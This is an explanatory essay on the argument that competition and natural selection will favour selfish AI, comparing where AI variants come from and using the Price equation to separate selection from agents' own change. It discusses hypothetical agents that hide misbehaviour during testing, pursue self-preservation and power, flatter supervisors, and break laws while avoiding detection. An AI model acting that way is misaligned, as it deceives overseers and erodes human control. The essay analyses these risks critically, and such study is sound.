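# Natural-selection arguments for selfish AI: new models or self-changing agents as the source of variation

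## The argument that selection will make AI selfish

According to natural-selection arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI systems that preserve themselves and gather power, much as natural selection favours organisms that spread at the expense of others. Later writers respond to the version in Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it for a wide audience. It is about future agents that match people at a growing range of paid work, more than the chatbots of the day.

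### Models, releases and agents

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the program does well on its training task. Developers release a model when they let others use it, either by running it for them or by publishing its weights for download. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short, that adjusts an existing model's weights to suit a particular job or manner.

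An agent is a model inside a software loop. The model proposes an action, such as running code or sending an email, and the software carries it out and feeds back the result. The model then proposes the next action. A deployed agent does this for real users. Its weights usually don't change after release, but its memory can. Agent memory is text or data that the agent stores outside the weights, in a file or database, and reads later, so a note from Monday can change what the agent does on Friday.

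In the selection argument, two AI systems are different variants if they differ in a trait that can affect how widely people use or copy them. The difference may be in their weights, instructions or stored memory.

### The argument in four steps

Hendrycks states his case as two premises and a conclusion. It is easier to examine in four steps:

1. AI systems will meet the Lewontin conditions, which together suffice for natural selection.
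2. Competition among companies and among states will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, strong enough to override much of what designers intend.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the circumstances that make animals altruistic will not hold between AI systems and people.
4. So the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

Hendrycks writes in the paper that selection "may be" a dominant force and that the conclusion "seems likely", but in lecture slides of the same title he heads the argument with the unqualified claim that advanced AIs will be selfish.

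The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin published three conditions for natural selection in 1970, and Hendrycks restates them for things that do not breed. Variation means that individuals differ in their traits. AI agents could differ in their goals, their models of the world or how well they plan. Retention means that later versions resemble earlier ones, whether because a developer modified the old version, reused its training data or trained a new system to imitate it. Differential fitness means that variants spread at different rates. For an AI system, fitness is how much others copy it, imitate it or keep it in use.

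One of his illustrations is a pair of AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work together. A hundred agents are at work, half of each kind. Every month, operators retire 20% of the easily removed agents and 5% of the entangled ones, and replace them with copies of the agents still running. The entangled share rises from 50% to 54% after one month and to about 85% after ten, though no operator asked for an agent that was hard to remove. If all hundred agents were alike, retiring some of them could not change the mix. If operators retired both kinds at the same rate, the shares would change only by chance. If the replacements did not resemble the survivors, the effects of each month's retirements would not accumulate.

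Hendrycks and Lewontin word that last condition differently. Hendrycks counts retention as met by any similarity between one version and the next. Lewontin's 1970 wording, which the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), is stricter: parents and offspring must be correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. Replacements that kept the old agents' tone of voice but lost their entanglement would meet the looser condition without inheriting whatever made those agents survive.

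Even so, these requirements are weak, and many harmless things meet them. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it failed on more and more websites, Microsoft issued the final version in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. This kind of selection produced tabbed browsing and pop-up blockers. So Step 1 can be true without implying anything alarming. Hendrycks treats the remaining question as one of how strong selection will be, and says it will be intense if AI systems are many and varied, if they adapt quickly, and if firms and states compete hard.

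For step 2, Hendrycks tells a story about delegation, which he labels speculative. Firms first hand over emails and software fixes. After months in which nobody needs to correct the output, they drop the checks to save money. Later they assign vague, open-ended tasks and give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms and countries that delegate less fall behind. Customers also give agents rules of their own, and a less scrupulous company might replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has every option the first has, plus others, so it should do better over enough occasions, provided that getting caught is rare or lightly punished. Eventually AI systems help to build their successors, and the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation. Hendrycks also acknowledges that coordination on an unprecedented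 scale could remove the competition the story depends on.

Step 3 starts with animal behavior. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. A population of pure altruists is similarly unstable, because the first few individuals that exploit the rest leave more copies of themselves. Animals do help one another, and Hendrycks examines whether any of the main mechanisms behind this help would protect people.

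Reciprocity benefits a party only while the other has something to give back, and he expects people to have little to offer systems far more capable than they are. He concedes that reciprocity might still make sense with systems about as capable as a person. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. AI systems have far more in common with one another than with people, so kin selection would lead them to favour each other. Group selection rewards cooperation inside a group and hostility towards outsiders, and groups of AI systems would do better without human members who contribute nothing. He is also unwilling to rely on more intelligent systems reasoning their way to kindness, because moral truths would have to exist and be open to reason, applying them would have to be good for people,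 and the systems would have to act on them.

### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour tends to increase the spread of its own information, often at the expense of others. The system needs no conscious motive, just as a cuckoo needs none to lay its egg in another bird's nest. "Its own information" extends beyond the individual, so a system that helps other AI systems but not people also counts as selfish. The definition also covers much ordinary automation. When an AI takes over a task and a person loses a job, he writes, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent.

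The definition usefully keeps consciousness out of the dispute, but it covers both a bookkeeping program that displaces a clerk and an agent that lies to prevent its own shutdown. Evidence that competition favours the first is not evidence that it favours the second. Boudry and Friederich use a narrower sense for future agents that understand their own situation. Such an agent is selfish to the extent that its continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. They also note that a cocker spaniel's genes can be called selfish, since they spread by producing dogs that people find cute. The dangerous behaviours on Hendrycks's list are deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Step 3 has to establish that selection produces these behaviours, and a population of very successful products would not be enough to establish that.

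### Why some careful developers are not enough

Most technical work on AI safety tries to make a given system behave well. Hendrycks argues that the risk would remain even if this work succeeded, because if some developers build AI systems that are altruistic towards people, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He illustrates this with a scenario he considers highly improbable, in which a single laboratory, staffed by trustworthy researchers, finds the method for human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, so nobody has much reason to develop a rival. Everyone is safe in that scenario because one group's intentions shape most or all of the agents in existence. If a second laboratory with lower standards appeared, the first one's good intentions would protect only its own customers, and only while it stayed in business.

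This claim depends on restraint being a disadvantage in the market or on the battlefield. If buyers or regulators reject unrestrained agents, selection favours the careful developer's agents. Hendrycks grants that some economic incentives for safety exist but judges that the demand for performance outweighs them. He cites the history of the field, in which developers gave up the rule-based programs of the 1990s, which could be inspected, for systems that learn by themselves and work better. This history shows people trading transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept an agent that works against its own user.

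### Instrumental convergence is a different argument

A separate argument for the same worry is instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation and gain resources, because it can do little towards the goal otherwise. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," a line Boudry repeats in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

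Russell's line is about one agent and its plans. It would apply to the first sufficiently capable planner anyone built, even without a second agent, copying or generations. Selection requires a population but no planning, so a system with no representation of its own future can still become common because it happens to be hard to remove.

The two arguments therefore fail under different conditions. Proof that capable agents can pursue goals without any tendency to protect themselves would undercut instrumental convergence, but selection might still build up that tendency over many generations. If competition ended, selection between rivals would stop, but a lone power-seeking planner would be as dangerous as before. Hendrycks thinks the predictions differ too. Bostrom's well-known example is an AI that tries to take over the world to make paperclips. Hendrycks objects that a system with such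 an obsession would not be very fit among many competing agents. He instead expects "fitness convergence", in which systems that can edit their own values come to value their own spread, because those that value anything else fall behind.

He does not fully separate the two, though. In his story of delegation, many agents develop self-preservation because they cannot achieve their goals once they stop functioning. Here instrumental convergence produces the trait, and selection then spreads it. The combination is coherent, but a reader who doubts instrumental convergence needs another account of where the trait began. Boudry doubts it, writing in the Quillette essay that it rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation fit together, whereas Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

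### The debate since 2023

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* restated the argument more briefly in June 2023. Boudry and Friederich's reply appeared online in 2024 and in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Predictions that machines will supplant people go back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and many of the early ones treated evolution as a climb towards higher intelligence. Boudry and Friederich commend Hendrycks for using a rigorous definition of evolution instead, and they accept that AI development meets it. They reject his conclusion because people still decide which systems get copied, as breeders do with dogs, but they agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

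In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think current trends may soon produce such systems. Boudry objected in the same journal that they overstate how close such systems are. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* that with stakes this high, regulators should act before the danger is obvious, and cited Hendrycks as an expert who had reached a similar view. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry still denies that present systems have drives of their own but endorses Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.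 Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous and differ mainly over how near it is. On 10 July Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for a measurable test of when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

### Where the variants come from

Selection can act only on variants that already exist. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect many differing AI systems, but he leaves largely open what process produces the differences. Boudry and Friederich ask whether the mutations of AI will be copying errors or deliberate changes by designers, and they find no clear answer in his paper. Hendrycks treats the variants as the products of rival developers when he argues that it is not enough for only some developers to be careful, but as agents that rewrite their own code when he describes evolution at digital speed.

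Fixed models and self-changing agents form different populations. A fixed model keeps the same weights and standing instructions until someone replaces it, so new variants appear only when a developer builds them, and the developer can test each one before release. A self-changing agent alters its own weights, memory, instructions, tools or code after release, in ways that affect its later behaviour, and its developer may never see the result. Which of the two supplies the variants in the argument for selfish AI, and would the conclusion still hold if the other did?

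## Four sources of variation in the argument

The AI variants that selection could act on may arise before or after release, and either people or AI systems may make them. Combining these two distinctions gives four sources of variation.

| | People make the variant | AI systems make the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers train a new model | AI systems build a successor model |
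| After release | Customers adapt a released model | Deployed agents change themselves |

Each version has its own release, so a company that retrains its chatbot and then puts the new version online has made a variant before release, even if the old version was in use for a year. The maker is whoever chooses what will be different. A programmer who specifies a change and has an AI system type it out is still the maker, and an AI system that picks the change itself is the maker even if a manager approved the budget. Much real work falls between these two cases. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing part in designing the next generation.

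AI models can have traits that their developers did not intend. Hendrycks recalls that within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to prevent such answers. The model had not changed since its release, and people had only learned more about it, so this example counts as variation among the models that developers train.

### Developers who train new models

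In a short section on variation, Hendrycks mostly argues that there will be many differing AI systems, and says little about how the differences arise. He expects agents to spread and improve gradually, so he doubts that a single system will go suddenly from incompetence to mastery of everything while the rest of the world has none. He also argues that variety is useful, since a farmer who plants several strains of seed loses less to any one disease, and a group of differing models tends to be more accurate than one model alone. He cites a theorem of the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher that a population adapts faster the more variation it contains. These reasons for wanting variety apply whether the differences come from training runs or from agents that edit themselves.

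Where he names makers, they are mostly organisations. He says armed forces will want large AI projects of their own, and corporations will want systems that maximise profit. In an appendix comparing ten things that evolve, from organisms to car designs, he lists differences in algorithms, data sources and computing resources as the variation among AI agents. Developers normally settle all of these before release. His examples of retention also often involve developers producing new versions or models. Google improves the Chrome browser one version at a time, and even a model trained from scratch inherits the architecture, datasets and training environments that worked for earlier ones.

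These models support step 1 of the argument, that AI systems will meet the Lewontin conditions, and the claim that a few careful developers are not enough. Without new models, step 1 would still hold, because customers could turn one model into many variants. The claim about careful developers would need a different basis, since no careless rival would be training a competing model. It might still hold if buyers could alter a careful developer's model. In Hendrycks's optimistic scenario, one trustworthy laboratory supplies everybody, selling its algorithm to governments and corporations, and he doesn't say what would stop them from altering it.

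### Customers who adapt released models

In Hendrycks's story of delegation, customers give their agents custom goals, such as designing a company's next car or fixing the bugs in an operating system. They also add side-constraints, which are rules about what the agent may not do while pursuing its goal. He expects these uses to produce wide variation, and in his section on variation he adds individuals who fine-tune a general model for their own needs. Customers can create many variants by changing the goals and side-constraints, without training more models. For example, five models, twenty job descriptions and two versions of a rule about obeying the law can be combined into 200 variants.

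His clearest example of a variant with a selfish advantage, the agent told "don't get caught breaking the law", comes from this source. The corporation supplies the instruction, and the model that receives it may be identical to the one a law-abiding competitor uses. The market then selects between the two agents, so the example supports step 3, that selection favours selfish behaviour, without requiring any agent to change itself.

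Step 3 would still hold in principle if customers could not adapt anything, because a developer could train an equally lax model and sell it. But each lax variant would then require a training run, and a regulator would have to inspect only a handful of developers instead of every customer.

Instructions can also be passed on separately from a model's weights. A firm that replaces its model can reuse the old instructions, so a lax rule can outlast the model it was first used with. A rival that hears of the firm's success can give the same rule to a different model. This counts as retention as long as the new model follows the rule much as the old one did.

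### AI systems that build successors

Later in the same story, AI systems help to build their successors. In his section on retention, Hendrycks imagines AI systems that spend computing power on successors of their own choosing, design them, and produce their training data. This source of variation supports step 2, that selection will be strong enough to override much of what designers intend. It also helps explain his claim that several generations could pass within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime.

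Step 2 also has support that doesn't depend on AI-built variants. In the appendix, Hendrycks argues that competition constrains companies so much that their choice of which AI to build is best understood as natural selection. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. A reader who accepts this can keep step 2 even if people continue to design every model, but would have to give up the prediction that the original designers' intentions soon become irrelevant. The process would also be much slower, since human teams do not produce a new model every few minutes.

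Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models only this source. In his model, each AI program proposes its own descendants. People have no say in what it proposes, but they decide how much computing power the descendants get and can decline to run them. AI systems could therefore write every variant while people still chose among them.

### Agents that change themselves

In his discussion of the erosion of safety, Hendrycks writes that deployed AI systems that adapt by themselves could change thousands of times an hour without supervision and acquire behaviour that nobody saw in testing. Self-improvement, in which a system makes large enhancements to itself at will, would make it even less predictable. He contrasts this with humans, who cannot redesign their own brains. He also describes an adaptive agent that starts with only slight selfish tendencies. As it gains power,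 selfish behaviour proves useful for its other goals and is reinforced long after testing has ended.

This source of variation supports two claims. One is that testing before release will not protect people, since a test covers only the agent that existed at the time. This claim has separate support that could apply even to a fixed model. Hendrycks describes an agent that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until release, much as Volkswagen's cars used software to lower their emissions during official tests.

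The other claim, fitness convergence, does depend on self-change as Hendrycks states it, because he derives it from AI systems that can edit their own values. Without that ability, systems that value their own spread would have to come from a developer, a customer or an AI-run project, and selection could favour them only as fast as those sources supplied them.

His example of an adaptive agent with growing selfish tendencies is different, because it involves one agent learning, with no selection among agents. One of the paths in his section on retention is similar. In it, AI systems alter their own strategies and keep the ones that work best. An agent that does this retains a strategy over its own lifetime, but retention between variants begins only when another agent receives the strategy. The Price equation separates change within agents from change due to selection among them.

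### From human-made to AI-made variants

In Hendrycks's account, the sources of variation appear in sequence. At first, companies use different models for different tasks, and customers specialise them. Agents that seek power then persuade their overseers to grant them more freedom. Once people have lost control over what agents do, they also lose control over the next generation, which AI systems now help to produce. After these "early stages", Hendrycks writes, people will have little control over how AI is shaped.

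His evidence is about products that people built and replaced: web browsers, chess programs, and the learning systems that displaced rule-based programs. But his most alarming predictions, of rapid drift and of values lost to competition, are about variants that AI systems make. The evidence is therefore relevant to those predictions only if the early stage leads into the later one.

Hendrycks gives two reasons why AI systems would come to make new variants themselves. Selfish agents could erode human control from within, and firms have an economic motive to hand over work, including AI development, wherever AI systems do it faster and more cheaply. The economic motive would operate even if every early agent were perfectly docile. So a critic who showed that competition among human-made models rewards docility would refute only the first reason.

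Hendrycks switches from one source of variation to another in mid-paragraph, so the change is easy to miss. He begins with AI systems that run projects to develop new ones, and a few lines later they are copying their own code and editing the copies, eventually hundreds or thousands of times an hour. He gives a similar figure, thousands of changes an hour, for adaptive agents that have already been released. An edited copy that runs beside the original is a new variant and could be counted as a generation, but a change inside one running agent may be only a line in a memory file that the agent overwrites a minute later. If both count as generations, the number of rounds of selection will be far too high. Hendrycks also writes that many generations will pass in a short time as development speeds up "or AIs self-improve", which combines two processes that would have to meet the retention condition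 in different ways.

### Copying errors, designed changes and the size of the step

Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not say whether mutations will be copying errors or designers' changes, and they describe biological mutation for comparison. DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 letters, but in the cells of animals, plants and fungi, proofreading and repair generally reduce this to one mutation per ten billion letters copied, or fewer. Offspring therefore resemble their parents closely, but new variants keep appearing. The error rate of digital copying depends on the equipment, electrical noise and even cosmic rays.

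Copying errors of this sort look like a poor source of variants, because software that copies large files commonly checks the result, so most copies are exact. Boudry and Friederich's list of marginal cases of natural selection includes most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but have no source of mutation. A set of weights that people copied a million times without alteration would be a similar case. Copying errors are not a separate item among the four sources because every process Hendrycks describes involves a person or an AI system choosing some change.

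Boudry and Friederich also ask whether the variation would come mainly from small changes or large ones. They expect wholesale replacements and leaps designed from scratch, whether the designers are human engineers or self-improving AI systems. Harris similarly argues that AI-built successors may have little in common with their designers after a single generation. He contrasts them with DNA mutations, which are small, random and roughly reversible.

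Changes after release can involve much smaller edits. A customer can relax the rule about breaking the law by adding two words, though the agent may then behave very differently. Similarly, Boudry and Friederich mention that a single mutation can produce an extra limb. The notes that an agent adds to its memory are closest to the gradual steps of biological evolution, but unlike mutations, they have a purpose.

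Boudry and Friederich accept step 1. They agree that Lewontin's conditions do not restrict the source of variation, so guided search can satisfy them as well as random mutation can. They object to the inference that follows. If the conditions can hold whatever the source of variation, then meeting them cannot show that AI development resembles the process that produced infanticidal lions.

The source of variation does matter under the stricter conditions in Hendrycks's appendix, which he takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. These require that a trait varies, that it is linked to how much information an individual leaves behind, and that the trait is partly responsible for this link. The variation must also be retained "without developmental bias", which roughly means that changes from one version to the next must not push the trait in a particular direction. Developers who make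 each new model more cautious than the last do push it, and so do agents that keep revising their notes towards some goal. The trait can then change without any selection, or even against the direction selection favours. Selection may still be at work, because Hendrycks presents the strict conditions as sufficient for evolution by natural selection and does not claim that they are necessary. But knowing which variants spread fastest would no longer be enough to predict how the trait will change.

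### Later statements of the argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside three months after the first paper, is more specific. In it, variation comes from many developers making different systems, and retention comes from developers basing their next models on their most successful ones and from rival companies imitating them. Both conditions therefore depend on variants made by humans, and the examples come from the industry as it existed then.

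The three authors later consider variants made by AI. They expect people to put some AI systems in charge of developing others, and they add that AI systems could deliberately update and improve themselves and so evolve extremely quickly. They discuss goal drift, in which an AI system's goals change as it adapts to new circumstances, under rogue AIs, separately from the evolutionary argument. This separation is useful because one system's goals can drift without any competition. But in the section on evolution, they still move from developers to AI systems as the source of variation without specifying which of them would have to supply the selfish traits.

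Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), keeps this separation, placing evolutionary pressures under the AI race and goal drift under rogue AIs. It returns to evolution in a chapter on collective action problems. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a page of review questions on the book's website, states that "the process of AI development" is likely to fulfil Lewontin's conditions. That wording fits new models better than agents that change in use, but it applies equally well whether a company's engineers build the new models or AI systems build their own successors.

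### When a change after release is heritable

A trained model or a written instruction lasts until someone replaces it, so other people can copy it. Changes that an agent makes during use are often less durable, and many never become variation that selection can act on.

Suppose a company runs 100 identical agents, and one day ten of them discover that flattering the supervisor earns better ratings. That evening the company replaces its ten worst-rated agents with copies of the ten flatterers. If it copies only the original model and instructions, and clears every agent's memory overnight, it starts the next day with no flatterers. The ratings affected which agents it copied, but the copies lacked the trait that earned those ratings. If instead each agent keeps its memory, and the company copies that too, twenty of the 100 agents flatter the next day.

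A change that an agent makes after release is heritable if it outlasts the session, reaches another agent or a later version, and has a similar effect there. A change can meet some of these requirements but not others. For example, a note may last for years in a file that no other agent opens, or an agent that runs on a different model may read the note and act on it differently.

A change that ends with its session is not heritable, but the tendency to make it may be, just as a weightlifter's children do not inherit her training but may inherit a body that responds well to it. If one company's model starts flattering users in half of its sessions and another company's does so in one out of fifty, that difference is in the weights and persists after the sessions end. Selection could then favour the first model. In that case, the variants are two fixed models, and the source of variation is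 the developers who trained them.

Memory files that pass from one agent to another are the simplest case of heritable variation. An agent writes a note about what worked, an employee or a program copies the file into a new agent, and the new agent behaves as the old one had learned to. The agent that wrote the note is the source of the variation, whoever copies the file. If the employee rewrites part of the file while copying it, that part counts as a customer's adaptation. The new agent may also run alongside the old one instead of succeeding it. Biologists call the passing of a trait between contemporaries horizontal transmission, and it means that a note could spread through a whole fleet of agents without anyone retiring or replacing any of them.

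Developers sometimes train a new model on text that a deployed agent produced. Hendrycks counts imitation of earlier AI systems as a path to retention, and says that it could pass on selfish behaviour. If the deployed agent was a fixed model, its outputs can pass on existing traits but add no new ones. If the agent changed itself during use and the change shows in its outputs, training can write that change into the successor's weights. In that case, the agent produced the new trait and the developer passed it on, probably after choosing which outputs to keep. The successor will also have new traits that the developer introduced. Because one AI system's traits can come from several of the four sources, it is more accurate to identify the source of a particular difference than to assign the whole system to one source.

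Hosted models, which a developer runs on its own computers for customers to use remotely, raise the opposite difficulty. The developer may replace the weights overnight and keep the product's name. To a customer this looks like an agent that changed after release, but the developer made the change and could have tested the new version first. In the scheme it is a newly trained model. The old version may disappear for all customers at once, including those who preferred it. The two versions then never compete for users, although the developer may have compared them beforehand, and the product still competes with those of other companies. The customers' existing instructions remain in use with a model they were not written for.

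Rapid change alone is not enough for selection to occur, as one of Harris's simplest examples shows. He imagines a single line of AI programs in which each designs exactly one successor. The programs may differ enormously, but only one kind exists at any time, so there are no alternatives to select from. Fitness, which in his model is the computing power that people allot to a program's descendants, can rise or fall along the line, even towards zero. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest value the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. He doesn't claim that the second assumption is necessary. It is a demanding form of retention, and an agent that keeps rewriting itself might not meet it.

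## Selection and inner change in one equation

In Harris's single line of programs, each program can differ enormously from the last without any selection. Selection can also change a population of agents even if no agent in it ever changes. Richard Lewontin, the biologist behind the three conditions for natural selection, named both processes in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin 1983). In their terms, evolution is transformational if the whole changes because every member does. For example, the stars as a group grow older because each star goes through the same stages, becoming a red giant and then a white dwarf. Evolution is variational, as in Darwin's theory, if the members differ and their proportions shift as some types persist and others disappear.

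Suppose agents that are lax about rules become more common in some industry. Operators may have copied the lax agents more often, which would be variational change, or each agent may have grown laxer with use, which would be transformational change. Counting the lax agents before and after doesn't show which happened, but the remedy depends on it. If the change was variational, operators would have to copy different agents, but if it was transformational, someone would have to stop the agents from changing or undo the changes.

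Lewontin's terms fit AI only loosely. The transformational theories in the essay describe change that unfolds from within in a fixed order, which the outside world can only trigger or block. An agent that revises its notes after a bad rating follows no fixed order, and two identical agents could become different because they serve different customers. Lamarck's giraffes, also in the essay, are a closer match because each stretches its neck during its life and passes the result on.

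The essay also claims that, as far as anyone knew, the evolution of living things is the only variational historical process. Hendrycks's web browsers seem to be a partial counterexample. People dropped Internet Explorer for its rivals, but Hendrycks also notes that browsers change every week as their makers fix bugs, so each product was changing while users chose among them. Many real cases combine selection with change within each product or organism, so it is useful to ask how much of the total change comes from each.

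### The Price equation

The theorist George Price published a formula for the selection part in 1970 and the full version in 1972. It is usually written like this:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

- $z$ is one agent's trait, expressed as a number. If the trait is laxness about rules, a lax agent scores 1 and a strict agent 0.
- $\bar z$ is the average of $z$ over all agents, which here is simply the lax share. $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next.
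- $w$ is an agent's fitness, the number of agents in the next round that derive from it, and $\bar w$ is the average fitness.
- $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, the covariance, is the average of $w$ times $z$, minus the average of $w$ times the average of $z$. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer.
- $\Delta z$, without the bar, is the difference between an agent's own trait and the average trait of its successors.
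- $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over all agents in the first round. Because $w$ is inside it, a change counts for more in an agent with many successors and for nothing in an agent with none.

The first term is selection, and the second is inner change, which biologists usually call transmission. An agent that stays in service counts as its own successor, so a self-changing agent can contribute to the second term even if nobody copies it.

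Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the formula in a few lines. Let $q_i$ be the share of agents of type $i$ in the first round, and $q_i'$ the share of the next round's agents that derive from type $i$, whatever they have since become. Let $z_i$ be the trait of type $i$ and $z_i'$ the average trait of its successors. Adding and subtracting the same quantity gives:

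$$\Delta\bar z=\sum_i q_i'z_i'-\sum_i q_iz_i=\sum_i (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i+\sum_i q_i'\,(z_i'-z_i)$$

The first sum on the right measures the effect of changing the shares while the traits keep their old values, and the second measures the effect of then changing the traits at the new shares. Similarly, the average price a shop's customers pay can rise because they switch to more expensive goods or because the goods go up in price. The derivation doesn't depend on genes or on any assumption about how copying works.

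### A worked example

In this invented example, 20 of 100 agents are lax and 80 are strict. Operators make an average of 1.5 copies of each lax agent and one copy of each strict agent, then retire the originals. The next round has 30 lax agents and 80 strict ones, so the lax share has risen from 20% to 27.3%.

In the equation, average fitness is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. The average of $w$ times $z$ is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, so the covariance is 0.30 − 1.1 × 0.20 = 0.08. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points. The second term is zero because the models are fixed and every copy is exact.

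Now suppose that 5% of the strict copies, or four of the 80, turn lax during the round, perhaps because they note down that skipping a rule saved time. The next round has 34 lax agents out of 110, or 30.9%. The second term is 0.8 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.04, and dividing by 1.1 gives 3.6 points. So selection accounts for 7.3 points of the 10.9-point rise and inner change for the other 3.6. Attributing the whole rise to selection would overstate its effect by half.

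Other kinds of change in the copies give very different results, although operators copy exactly as before:

| What happens to the copies | Selection (points) | Inner change (points) | Lax share in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay exact | +7.3 | 0 | 27.3% |
| 5% of strict copies turn lax | +7.3 | +3.6 | 30.9% |
| Half of the lax copies turn strict | +7.3 | −13.6 | 13.6% |
| Each copy has a 20% chance of being lax, whatever it came from | +7.3 | −7.3 | 20.0% |

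The selection term is the same in every row because it depends only on the original agents and how many copies each leaves. In the third row, the lax share falls even though the market still favours lax agents, as might happen if a developer patched them. Natural selection needs retention because, when copies do not resemble their originals at all, as in the last row, inner change cancels the whole effect of selection.

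The second term does not depend on who made the change. It is the same whether a strict agent turns lax because it edited its own memory or because its developer swapped in a retrained model. Separating the four sources of variation therefore requires not just the equation but also a record of how each change came about.

A model trained from scratch may have no predecessor in the population. Price's original scheme has no term for such newcomers, but Frank describes an extension by Peter Godfrey-Smith and the biologist Benjamin Kerr that adds one. If a developer released ten entirely new lax agents alongside the 110 exact copies, 40 of the 120 agents would be lax, or 33.3%. Selection among the older agents would account for half of that 13.3-point rise, and the newcomers for the other half. An analyst who counted the ten as successors of earlier agents would put their effect elsewhere in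 the equation.

Even with fixed models, the second term is zero only if the trait stays the same wherever the model works. In an example from Levins and Lewontin, fruit flies with the normal genes have about 1,100 cells in each compound eye if they develop at 15°C, but only 750 at 30°C. Two mutations that shrink the eye respond to temperature in opposite ways, so the temperature determines which mutant has more eye cells. Similarly, a fixed model might keep every rule while it answers emails and break some once it controls a bank account. If $z$ measures behaviour, giving all the agents bank accounts would show up as inner change, although their weights had stayed the same.

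### When selection and inner change pull in opposite directions

In the reverse case, again with invented figures, operators make one copy of each strict agent but only one copy for every two lax agents. If the types are fixed, each round halves the number of lax agents relative to strict ones. The lax share falls from 20% to 11.1%, then to 5.9%. It drops below 1% after five rounds and continues toward zero.

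With the same 5% inner change, it doesn't reach zero. If $p$ is the lax share in one round, the share in the next is:

$$p'=\frac{0.5p+0.05(1-p)}{1-0.5p}$$

The top line adds the surviving lax copies to the strict copies that have turned lax, and the bottom line is the average number of copies per agent. The lax share stays constant when $p'=p$, which simplifies to $p^2-1.1p+0.1=0$, or $(p-0.1)(p-1)=0$. The solution at 100% is unstable because any strict agent that appeared would spread. The other solution is 10%, and a population that starts at 20% moves toward it, reaching 15.6%, 13.0% and 11.6% in the first three steps.

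Counting agents gives the same result. Of 1,000 agents, 100 are lax and 900 are strict. The lax agents leave 50 copies and the strict ones leave 900, of which 45 turn lax. That makes 95 lax agents out of 950, which is still 10%. In each round, selection lowers the lax share by 4.7 percentage points and inner change raises it by the same amount. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of standstill as a balance between improvement through selection and decay in transmission.

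In this model, the lax share settles at the rate of inner change divided by the copying disadvantage, here 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. Even if operators stopped copying lax agents altogether, 5% of every new round would still be lax. If half or more of the strict copies turned lax each round, lax agents would take over even though operators copied them only half as often as strict ones. So careful selection is enough to remove an unwanted trait from a set of fixed models, but not from agents that keep reacquiring it.

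### Why selection from a fixed menu stops

In the first version of the example, where operators favour lax agents and copy them exactly, the lax share reaches 94% after ten rounds. The next ten rounds add only about six points, which brings the share to almost 100%.

The same limit applies with more than two types. Three fixed models might score 1, 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale of laxness. If operators always copy the model that scores 6 the most, the average climbs to 6 and stays there. If they always copy the one that scores 4 the most, the average ends at 4. A mixture can persist if operators' preferences change or if a model does well only while it is rare. But no pattern of copying can push the average above 6 or below 1 unless someone or something first makes a model that scores outside that range.

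Ronald Fisher's theorem, which Hendrycks cites, describes how selection uses up its own material. Fisher called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and Frank treats it as a special case of the selection term. If the trait being tracked is fitness itself, the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely it is spread. For exact copies, selection therefore raises average fitness by:

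$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

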